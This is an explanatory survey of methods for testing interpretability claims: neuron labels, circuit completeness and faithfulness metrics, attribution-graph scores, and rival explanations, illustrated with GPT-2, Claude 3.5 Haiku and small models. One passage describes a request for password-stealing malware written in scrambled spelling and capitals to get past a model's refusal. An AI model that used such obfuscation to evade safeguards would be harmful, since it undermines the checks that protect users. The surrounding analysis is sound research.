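Most work on labels tries to score them automatically. In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) then tested 300 labels from the top 0.6%, all with scores of at least 0.8, on new sentences.

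The neurons were active on 64% of the examples their labels covered, and the labels covered only half of the examples on which the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a Wednesday but not to a Thursday, and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 labels, those with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

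Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can score so well. The GPT-4 score used ten texts, of which five contained the neuron's highest activations and five were random. Suppose that a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The score reveals the mistake only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all texts do, the chance of this is

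1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p,

which is about 0.5% if one text in a thousand mentions that year. A test that deliberately includes "2001" finds the error at once.

They also tested the labels by intervention. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has on the same sentence with "2000" should change the answer to "2001". They ran similar tasks for several common concepts, editing up to thousands of neurons at once. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as random neurons did. Neurons chosen because their activation tracked the relevant words changed it much more often, so the layers did contain usable information, but the labels were a poor guide to it. These results concern single neurons in an old model and shouldn't be read as an estimate for current features. But a feature, like a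 neuron, can respond to years without the model using it to work out the next year.

Labels can also be vague. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether that label covers pasta or mozzarella, so a scorer can count almost any result in its favour.

Heap and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about label scores by comparing trained models with untrained, randomly initialised ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the two kinds of model had similar aggregate scores in several of the settings tested. Random networks can evidently have directions that respond to recognisable patterns in text, so a high score doesn't show that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues accordingly class label scores as evidence of association. They add that interventions can't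 establish a feature's exact meaning either. That is clearly true of a single edit, but a series of well-chosen edits can at least rule out most of the plausible alternatives.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically labels whole supernodes, which are groups of neurons, and scores the two halves of each label separately. For each group, it computes how much each earlier token contributed to the group's activation and how much the group contributes to each likely next token. A language model writes one half of the label for each set of numbers, and a second model tries to predict the numbers from that half alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers.

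Arora and colleagues tried this on eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For inputs, a human expert's labels scored 0.78 on average and the language model's scored 0.77. For outputs, the expert's labels scored 0.65 and the model's 0.81. The comparison favours the model, because they kept the best of its 20 attempts according to the same score. Still, the expert's labels for the "state" group described what activated it much better than what it did, scoring 0.93 for inputs but only 0.48 for outputs.

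*ADAG* then grouped the neurons automatically and set each group to zero. Most groups had little effect. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the model's top answer became "Texas", at 93%. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Both results fit the labels, but the second also fits a broader label. If the group represented the region rather than the state, removing it should also lower "Austin". The rise of "Oklahoma", a neighbouring state, doesn't show which label is right.

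### How to test a label

Testing a label starts with examples chosen to make it fail. A hard negative shares as much as possible with the texts that activate the feature but lacks the property in the label. For "Texas", good hard negatives would be Dallas, Georgia, Houston Street in New York, or a man named Austin. Texts about cooking make poor ones because the feature should be inactive on them under nearly any candidate label. The test also needs hard positives, such as "the Lone Star State" or Paris, Texas.

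How a feature should respond to a change in the input depends on what it is claimed to represent. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should still respond when the words change, whereas a feature for a particular word need not. So a feature for the state of Texas should respond to "the Lone Star State", but a feature for the word "Texas" doesn't have to. They also mention checking whether the same description fits unrelated features equally well. If it does, it is too general to identify any of them.

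Twenty or thirty examples give only a rough answer. If a feature does not activate on any of 20 independently chosen hard negatives, the 95% upper limit on how often it activates on negatives of that kind is about 14%. With 100 hard negatives, the limit is about 3%.

The researcher should replace the component's values with those it takes on matched prompts, chosen so that the candidate labels predict different results. For example, one group of features in the Dallas prompt might have three possible labels. Houston is also in Texas, but Oakland is not. If nothing compensates for the edit, the labels predict the following.

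| Values written in | "Texas" | "Dallas" | "A question about a capital" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | "Austin" falls | "Austin" falls | "Austin" falls |
| From the Houston prompt | No change | "Austin" falls | No change |
| From the Oakland prompt | "Austin" falls | "Austin" falls | No change |

The other two edits together can distinguish the three labels, but setting the features to zero can't. The neurons in the study by Yavuz matched the last column. The values must come from all the positions where the group is active, and the prompts should differ only in the city. Features that are active only on the Oakland prompt are also worth including, because a group chosen on the Dallas prompt may be unable to represent California.

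Before running these tests, the researcher should write down the predictions for her own label and at least one rival. She should record which examples ought to activate the feature, which answer should rise or fall after each edit, and which results would make her give up her label. She also has to decide how to count borderline cases, such as whether a response to Tulsa, Oklahoma, is a hit or a miss for the label "Texas and nearby places".

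## Testing whether the circuit is complete

An experiment on one part of a circuit compares runs of the model with and without an edit. Anything the researcher left out of the circuit is present in both runs, so its contribution tends to cancel out. Suppose that Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Dallas question also depended on an unnoticed seventh group of features that added a fixed 2 logits to the margin for "Austin". Inhibiting "Texas", or any of the other known groups, would change the margin by exactly as much as if the seventh group didn't exist. A researcher could confirm every part of her circuit this way without discovering what was missing, so to test completeness she has to change the parts outside the circuit.

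### Faithful, minimal and complete

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for judging a whole circuit. Their circuit consisted of 26 attention heads that help GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit margin between the right name and the other one. To compute F(C), they ran the model with the output of every head outside C replaced by that head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model without a set of components K.

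- **Circuit faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C such that removing v from C∖K changes F substantially.

If K is empty, the completeness score is the difference between F(C) and F(M), so a complete circuit is always faithful, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose a model has three components for this task. D detects which name occurs twice, A uses that information to copy the other name, and B copies it when A is missing. The margin is 3 when A copies the name and 2.5 when B does. A researcher who has found only D and A proposes the circuit C = {D, A}.

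| K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful because B does nothing in the ordinary run. Only removing A alone shows that the circuit is missing something. Removing D, with or without A, also removes the information B needs, so the model fails just as the circuit does. Adding B would make the circuit complete, but removing B from the larger circuit would have no effect unless A were already gone. The minimality criterion therefore allows the researcher to remove a set K first.

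GPT-2 Small's average margin was 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, achieving 87% of the model's performance. Testing completeness was harder, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then classes of heads with the same function, and finally a greedy search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the score. The first two gave small scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's average margin. These sets mixed heads from different classes, and the team couldn't explain them.

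They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that make the right name less likely. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but knocking out random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. The completeness test therefore distinguished between two similarly faithful circuits, even though the full circuit failed the hardest version of the test. Both results cover only attention heads. The team left the MLPs running throughout, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out.

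The completeness score can fail too, when the effects of omitted components cancel. Suppose a circuit omits two components, one that always adds 2 logits to the margin and one that always subtracts 2. F(C∖K) and F(M∖K) are then equal for every K, so the circuit passes as complete. This is plausible because GPT-2 Small has heads that lower the score of the right name. To detect such a pair, the researcher has to remove the omitted components a few at a time instead of all at once.

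### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% also depends on how the team removed the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in such a test, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices.

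They then varied the ablation method for the same circuit. Ablating connections instead of heads gave much higher scores, and replacing values with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every token position, instead of treating positions separately, also lowered the score. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim about the circuit, which ablated individual connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. A circuit that outperforms the model is missing something that works against the answer, so a score of 130% is no better than one of 70%.

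A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before the percentage is calculated. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the margins first gives 2 out of 2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to about 540%. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that is 87% faithful on average may therefore match the model closely on few of the prompts, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low.

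Some of this variation comes from differences in what each ablation tests, not from measurement noise. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling that connection changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model, so whether it belongs in the circuit depends on the type of ablation. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation tests only whether a circuit can choose between the names, while zero ablation also tests whether it can work out that a name comes next. Anyone claiming that a circuit is complete therefore has to specify the ablation as well as the behaviour.

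Later work has kept faithfulness as the main criterion. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits that distinguish animate from inanimate things in four open models. It patches a circuit's connections from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, measures how much of the difference in margin this restores, and selects the smallest circuit that restores at least 85%. This is a reasonable way to find a compact explanation, but not a complete one. In the example above, it would choose {D, A} over {D, A, B} because B adds nothing to the score. Patching clean values into a corrupted run is also a lenient test because, as Miller and colleagues explain, the clean information can then reach the output through connections outside the circuit.

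The circuit with the highest faithfulness score may not be the best of several candidates. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four automatic discovery methods 30 times per task and compared circuits of the same size on new prompts. In some cases, a method had produced a circuit that behaved better, but a worse one scored higher on faithfulness. Changing the ablation used for scoring changed how often this happened and how much worse the higher-scoring circuit was.

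### Comparing a circuit with chance

Interpreting a percentage also requires knowing what score a worthless circuit would get. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two were synthetic circuits that a compiler built into tiny transformers, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models. These circuits continue a repeated sequence (induction), predict variable names in Python documentation (docstring), choose between names, and complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one. Both synthetic circuits passed all three strict tests.

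| Test | What it checks | Hand-found circuits that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | The circuit beats the model about as often as the model beats the circuit | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's remaining performance is unrelated to its normal performance | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing any connection matters more than removing a random, irrelevant one | Induction, docstring |

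The name and year circuits in GPT-2 Small failed every strict test, but each was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the name circuit and about half from the year circuit without much loss of faithfulness. Some of these connections may belong to backups, which a complete circuit must include. The minimality test can count them as unnecessary because it removes one connection from an otherwise intact circuit, where backups aren't needed.

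The independence test comes closest to testing completeness, but passing it is weaker evidence than it sounds. A circuit passes if the test fails to detect a relationship, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test misses a relationship that exists. The test also removes the whole circuit at once, as in the last row of the D, A and B example, where doing so did not reveal the missing backup.

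*Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question, shows another weakness of testing a circuit by removing all of it. The rest of the model performed poorly whichever method had found the circuit, although the circuits themselves differed in quality. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the rest of the model scored between 0.1 and 0.2, about the same as randomly constructed circuits. A low score shows that the rest of the model can't do the task alone. It doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses, because a large cut almost anywhere in the model might have the same result.

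Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests more of the explanation at once. The researcher states which parts of the model matter and which inputs should be interchangeable for each part. The test replaces each part's value with its value on a supposedly interchangeable input, and replaces the values of parts said to be irrelevant with values from random inputs. If the explanation is right, performance should stay about the same. In its full form, the test treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider the full test impractical in many cases.

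A wrong explanation can also pass causal scrubbing if its errors cancel. Suppose one omitted component adds an amount s to the margin and another subtracts s, where s is 2 on the tested prompt and 5 on a random one. If the test takes both values from the same random prompt, they still sum to zero, and the test wrongly indicates that neither component matters. Drawing the two values from separate prompts would expose the error. Errors can also cancel across prompts, as when an explanation makes the margin 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half. The average margin is then correct, but reporting the error on each prompt would reveal the problem.

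### Scores for an attribution graph

Circuit tracing has its own two scores for how much a graph explains. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and multiply the edges along a path to get its strength. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a comparison of transcoder designs, defines the completeness score as the share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence on the answer. It defines the replacement score as the share of influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the answer without passing through an error node.

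Suppose a graph is a single chain from a token through two features to the answer, and at each of the three steps 80% of the input comes from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because nearly half of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes.

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, their 18-layer research model completes the patent-document sentence "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph built with the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. So features and tokens supply most of the input to the important nodes, but 39% of the influence on the answer can't be traced back to the prompt. With separate transcoders for each layer, the completeness score is nearly the same, at 0.78, but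 the replacement score is only 0.37.

Path length probably explains most of this difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. In a simple chain, 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is 0.60 and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. But shorter paths aren't necessarily more accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph merges into features at layer 1. It also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, their transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here. Some of the gain in the replacement score may therefore come from leaving out steps that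 the model takes.

Pruning lowers the scores further because the removed nodes count as errors. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", Ameisen and colleagues report the following.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

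Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read, but 30% of the input to the important nodes then comes from sources that are missing from the graph or can't be interpreted.

The completeness score measures influence within the local replacement model, which may work differently from the original model, and it involves no intervention. It therefore does not test completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense. Because the score uses absolute values, a feature that pushes against the answer counts as much as one that pushes towards it. A feature also counts in full if its label is wrong or missing.

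A graph can easily get a perfect replacement score without explaining anything. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built graphs from a model's own neurons and notes that the score reaches 1.0 if the graph includes all of them, but nobody could read such a graph. The number of active features matters for transcoders too. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, one of the four designs tested had the second-best replacement score even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs worst. The paper's explanation is that this design used 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the best design, so influence had more routes through features. Scores from two graphs are therefore hard to compare unless the graphs use a similar number of features.

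### What the graph leaves out

The scores count error nodes as missing, and sometimes these nodes hide almost everything of interest. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a request for password-stealing malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph shows features for refusal but not how the model recognised the request. The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind in training. In their other examples, they found recognisable mechanisms despite the error nodes, but those nodes still supplied part of the computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that in circuits built from sparse autoencoders, removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

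The scores don't count what the graph misses by freezing the attention patterns. In another example, Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answers "B". The graph traces this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", along with direct influence from the letter itself. This is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the model chose B over A or C. The model made that choice when an attention head selected which option to copy from, and the graph treats that selection as fixed.

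On closer investigation, the team found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed they were crucial. The team suspects these features direct attention to B, but much of the mechanism remains a guess. A graph like this could have a high completeness score, because influence does pass through features and tokens. A researcher who inhibited the "(b)" feature and saw the answer change would confirm a real step but still not know how the model picked the date. Ameisen and colleagues say they have found many prompts where this problem makes their graphs essentially useless, and they chose case studies where it mattered less.

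The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a model sometimes gives an answer because other features have suppressed one. Haiku has "can't answer" features that make it refuse to guess, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features are suppressed, but they don't appear in the graph because their activation is zero. The team found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt from each pair. The team also suggests looking for inactive features that switch on when the researcher ablates an active one, as in the search for backups.

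### Testing the diagram that readers see

The diagrams in papers are much simpler than the pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure whether these diagrams are sufficient, because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those for maths problems. That is reasonable for a diagram meant to show one mechanism, but it means that a full graph's score of 0.80 cannot be used to judge whether the simplified diagram is sufficient.

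Tools now exist for scoring the simplified version. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically and applies Neuronpedia's versions of the two scores, which count only influence from the grouped features. Everything outside the groups, including the boring features, is treated as unexplained. These scores apply to the published diagram, but they still describe only the replacement model.

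A diagram with few groups also makes Wang and colleagues' test more practical. Six supernodes have only 64 subsets, so a researcher could measure |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| in the original model for every subset K. She would first have to list the uninteresting features she will keep running, because otherwise she could rescue a failed circuit by adding more of them later. She would also have to decide whether to keep the error terms. Keeping them helps the circuit in ways nobody can interpret, but removing them may break the model for reasons unrelated to the omitted features, so it is best to report both results.

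Freezing the attention patterns raises a similar problem, because it gives the circuit information about which positions to attend to and can keep a backup hidden. Repeating the comparison without freezing attention would show how much the result depends on this. Even 64 small scores would not prove the circuit complete, since the sets that exposed the gaps in GPT-2 Small's circuit cut across the groups researchers had defined. A greedy search over individual features is a harder test, and passing it would be much stronger evidence that the circuit is complete.

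## Testing the circuit against rival explanations

Even a circuit that passes a hard completeness test may not be the only explanation that fits. An experiment favours one explanation over another only if the two predicted different results. When researchers suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features and activate its California ones, the model answers "Sacramento", as the two-step explanation predicts. How strongly this supports the two-step explanation depends on what the other explanations predicted.

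### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures this credit:

likelihood ratio = P(result | circuit) / P(result | rival).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the circuit explanation is right, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is right. Multiplying the odds of the circuit explanation against its rival before the experiment by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the result looks.

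One rival explanation is that Haiku has memorised the Dallas sentence together with its ending, so that no representation of a state helps to produce "Austin". If so, swapping Texas for California should either leave "Austin" in place or disrupt the model unpredictably. Suppose the probability that the swap produces "Sacramento" is 0.8 under the two-step circuit and 0.02 under pure memorisation. That answer is then 40 times as likely under the circuit, so someone who began with even odds should now favour the circuit by 40 to 1. The probabilities are guesses, but the result counts strongly against pure memorisation.

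Sacramento is not the best capital for this purpose, though, because it already got a probability of 33%, just behind Albany, when Lindsey and colleagues only inhibited the "Dallas" features. A model with a disrupted memory might therefore fall back on Sacramento. If it did so one time in three, the ratio would be only about 2.4. The 97% that "Sacramento" reached in the swap is still hard to explain as a fallback. The Georgia swap also avoids most of the problem, since Atlanta was not one of the two leading answers in the inhibition experiment.

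A milder version of the memorisation explanation fits the evidence better. Haiku presumably knows the state capitals, even if it answers "Austin" from memory on the Dallas prompt. The injected California features could then trigger a state-to-capital step that the prompt doesn't normally use. This explanation predicts "Sacramento" about as well as the circuit does. Inhibiting "Texas" alone provides better evidence against it, because that made "Austin" unlikely, while inhibiting "state" at the same multiplier did not. Since the graph also contains the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, the realistic dispute is about how much each route contributes.

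### A rival that predicts the same answer

A rival explanation is that the California features directly promote "Sacramento" whenever they are active, and the model never combines "California" with "capital". This explanation also predicts "Sacramento" after the swap, so the ratio is close to 1. It can explain the swaps to Georgia, British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire too, if each group of features promotes its own capital, so the combined ratio for all five swaps is still close to 1.

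When the researchers inhibited the "capital" group in an earlier experiment, the most likely next word became "Texas", which is evidence that the Texas features don't simply carry "Austin". But we can infer little from this about the California features, which came from a different prompt.

A better test would ask a different question about the state. In a hypothetical experiment, the researcher would start with the prompt "the largest city in the state containing Dallas is", whose answer is Houston, and make the same swap at the same strength.

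| Top answer after the swap | Probability if the features stand for California | Probability if they carry "Sacramento" | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 |
| Sacramento | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1/14 |
| Anything else | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

A researcher should first check that the unedited model answers "Houston", and that it answers "Los Angeles" when the prompt has Oakland in place of Dallas. Otherwise a failed intervention would not be evidence about the features. "Los Angeles" could also appear because the group of features includes one for that city, so it would help to ask for the state's postal abbreviation too. If the same features produce the Californian answer to several questions, it is hard to argue that they carry only one particular answer.

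In another test, the researcher keeps the original prompt, makes the swap and inhibits the "capital" group at the same time. If the model normally combines state and capital, the top answer should become "California", just as it became "Texas" before. If the features carry "Sacramento", the answer should stay "Sacramento". Because this test combines several strong edits, an incoherent answer would be difficult to interpret.

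A large ratio shows only that the circuit predicted the result better than the rival it was compared with, and both could be wrong. Researchers also have to write down the probabilities before the run, because the ratio is weaker evidence if they choose the test that happened to work.

### The labels without the connections

A useful rival to a whole attribution graph is a list of its active features and their labels, without the edges. Someone who knows only that features for Texas and for capitals are active on the Dallas prompt could guess many of the intervention results. If they guess as well as someone who has the graph, the successful interventions are not evidence for the edges.

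In Ameisen and colleagues' ablations on 20 prompts, a feature's influence in the graph predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation did. They did not compare the graph with a person reading the feature labels, who may predict the effect better than activation alone does.

To compare the labels alone with the labels and edges, a researcher could give each to a different forecaster and have both assign probabilities to the results of a set of edits before the edits are run. Suppose the forecaster with the edges gives each result that later occurs a probability of 0.6, and the other gives it 0.4. Each result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the edges, which is weak evidence, but ten independent results have a combined ratio of about 58. Edits to the same prompt are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Still, many results like these can be stronger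 evidence than one dramatic swap that every explanation predicted.

The feature dictionary used to describe the circuit also has rivals. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score on those evaluations is therefore little reason to prefer a trained dictionary to a nearly random one.

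### Counting the explanations of a small network

Nobody can list every rival explanation of a large language model, but researchers can try to do so for a small enough network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network in their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

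They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible part of the network with the rest removed and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value could be read from the neuron's activation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 altogether.

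The algorithm-first search began with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. It looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate gates when values were patched in from other inputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in it.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanations. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

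The counts overstate the problem. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit, so 85 circuits represent fewer than 85 different mechanisms. Two different algorithms both passed the patching test, which is more troubling because it doesn't depend on how circuits are counted.

It is hard to know what this means for language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four. Language models learn many tasks, which might reduce the number of alternatives, but they are also far larger. In a somewhat bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers acknowledge the gap between toy networks and transformers, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has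 to show why.

### Edits that separate two readings

The right edit removes some of this ambiguity. For example, a network might have inputs A and B, hidden values p = A − B and q = B − A, and output max(0, p) + max(0, q), where an output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| A | B | p | q | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

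On one reading, a hidden value is "on" when it is above zero. p means "A but not B", q means "B but not A", and the output is 1 if at least one is on. On another reading, a hidden value is "on" when it is zero or above. p is off only when B alone is 1, q is off only when A alone is 1, and the output is 1 if at least one is off. Both readings give the right answer on all four inputs.

If we run the network on A = 0, B = 1 and patch in p from the run with A = 1, B = 0, both hidden values are 1, so both are on under either reading. The output should be 1 under the "at least one on" reading and 0 under the "at least one off" reading. The network outputs 2, which counts as 1, so the edit rules out the "at least one off" reading.

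*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, from a series of posts about a small XOR network, compares several subcircuits that reproduced the network's outputs equally well. The post patches values between clean and corrupted runs and gives each subcircuit four scores. Two of these, sufficiency and necessity, measure the effect of the subcircuit itself. Several candidates had perfect scores, so these two measures did not separate them. The other two measure whether the rest of the network can restore the answer without the subcircuit, and whether corrupting the rest of the network destroys the answer. One subcircuit did best on both.

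But several variants of that subcircuit, with the same neurons and different connections, scored exactly the same. The experiment covers one toy network and four inputs, so it can't show which tests work best in general. It does give a reason to include edits outside the circuit when two candidates are tied, since both may have been bound to pass the tests that edit inside it.

### Eighteen Lion King neurons

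Yavuz's second study looks for alternatives in trained language models, starting from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire gave the model Qwen3-32B a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar", the character who kills Simba's father. Goodfire then removed 18 neurons that it had found in an attribution graph and called the "Lion King" group. After the removal, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

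The random control makes it reasonable to conclude that the group matters. But Yavuz says Goodfire's write-up doesn't report how the company chose the group's size, how it removed the neurons or what smaller groups would do.

The neurons may also be mislabeled. If they represented the film, removing them might be expected to lead the model away from it, but the model then answers "Simba", the film's main character. Perhaps the neurons help with the second step, from Simba to his father's killer, and without them the model stops after the first. Yavuz found that smaller models typically make this kind of mistake without any intervention. For example, when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set, they answer "Denmark".

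Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions of this type and gave them to three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models got only about half right, and the analysis kept those with a clear correct answer. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values at the last token with those from the question that asks only for the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". An answer "flips" when the model's score for the intermediate answer (Simba) is higher than its score for the final one (Scar). As in the study of capitals, Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

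| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions analysed | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Smallest flipping subset for *The Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

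The full group was rarely needed. In 17 of 28 cases, either of two entirely different sets of neurons could flip the answer. A researcher who had found only one set might have presented it as the mechanism.

Disjoint sets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the original logit margin was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results.

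Some of the link between small margins and disjoint flipping sets is probably arithmetic. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and 12 neurons are enough for two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, so two separate groups would need 18. When the effects add up and all point the same way, disjoint flipping sets can exist only if the whole group lowers the margin by more than twice its starting value. The effects in the study were roughly additive, so small margins should produce disjoint sets even if the model has only one mechanism.

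Two disjoint sets of neurons may be two halves of one mechanism to which every neuron contributes a little, as in an ADDER gate, rather than two separate circuits. The finding is therefore strong evidence against identifying the mechanism with a particular handful of neurons, but much weaker evidence against a single mechanism spread over all 12.

It is also uncertain whether the neurons carry "Simba". Patching lowered the score for the final answer and raised the score for the intermediate one, which is consistent with the patched values carrying "Simba". But values from a different two-step question also lowered the margin, by about 85–92%, so part of the effect is disruption that doesn't depend on "Simba". Yavuz identified the disjoint sets from the margins and did not check them against the model's written answers. Patching four of the smallest sets for the *Lion King* question in Qwen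 did make the model write "Simba", but all four shared the same two neurons.

The fractions in the table are rough, because the models are small and the way Yavuz chose the 12 neurons favours those that matter individually. But they are unlikely to be a quirk of Yavuz's method. Yavuz cites *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), in which another group found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, all sparse and faithful.

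### Translations that make any algorithm fit

A rival explanation can also keep the same components but use a different translation from their activations to the variables of an algorithm. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if editing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding edit in the network. Finding the corresponding edit requires a translation, usually a rotation of the activations, as in distributed alignment search (DAS).

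In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under assumptions they consider mild. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output.

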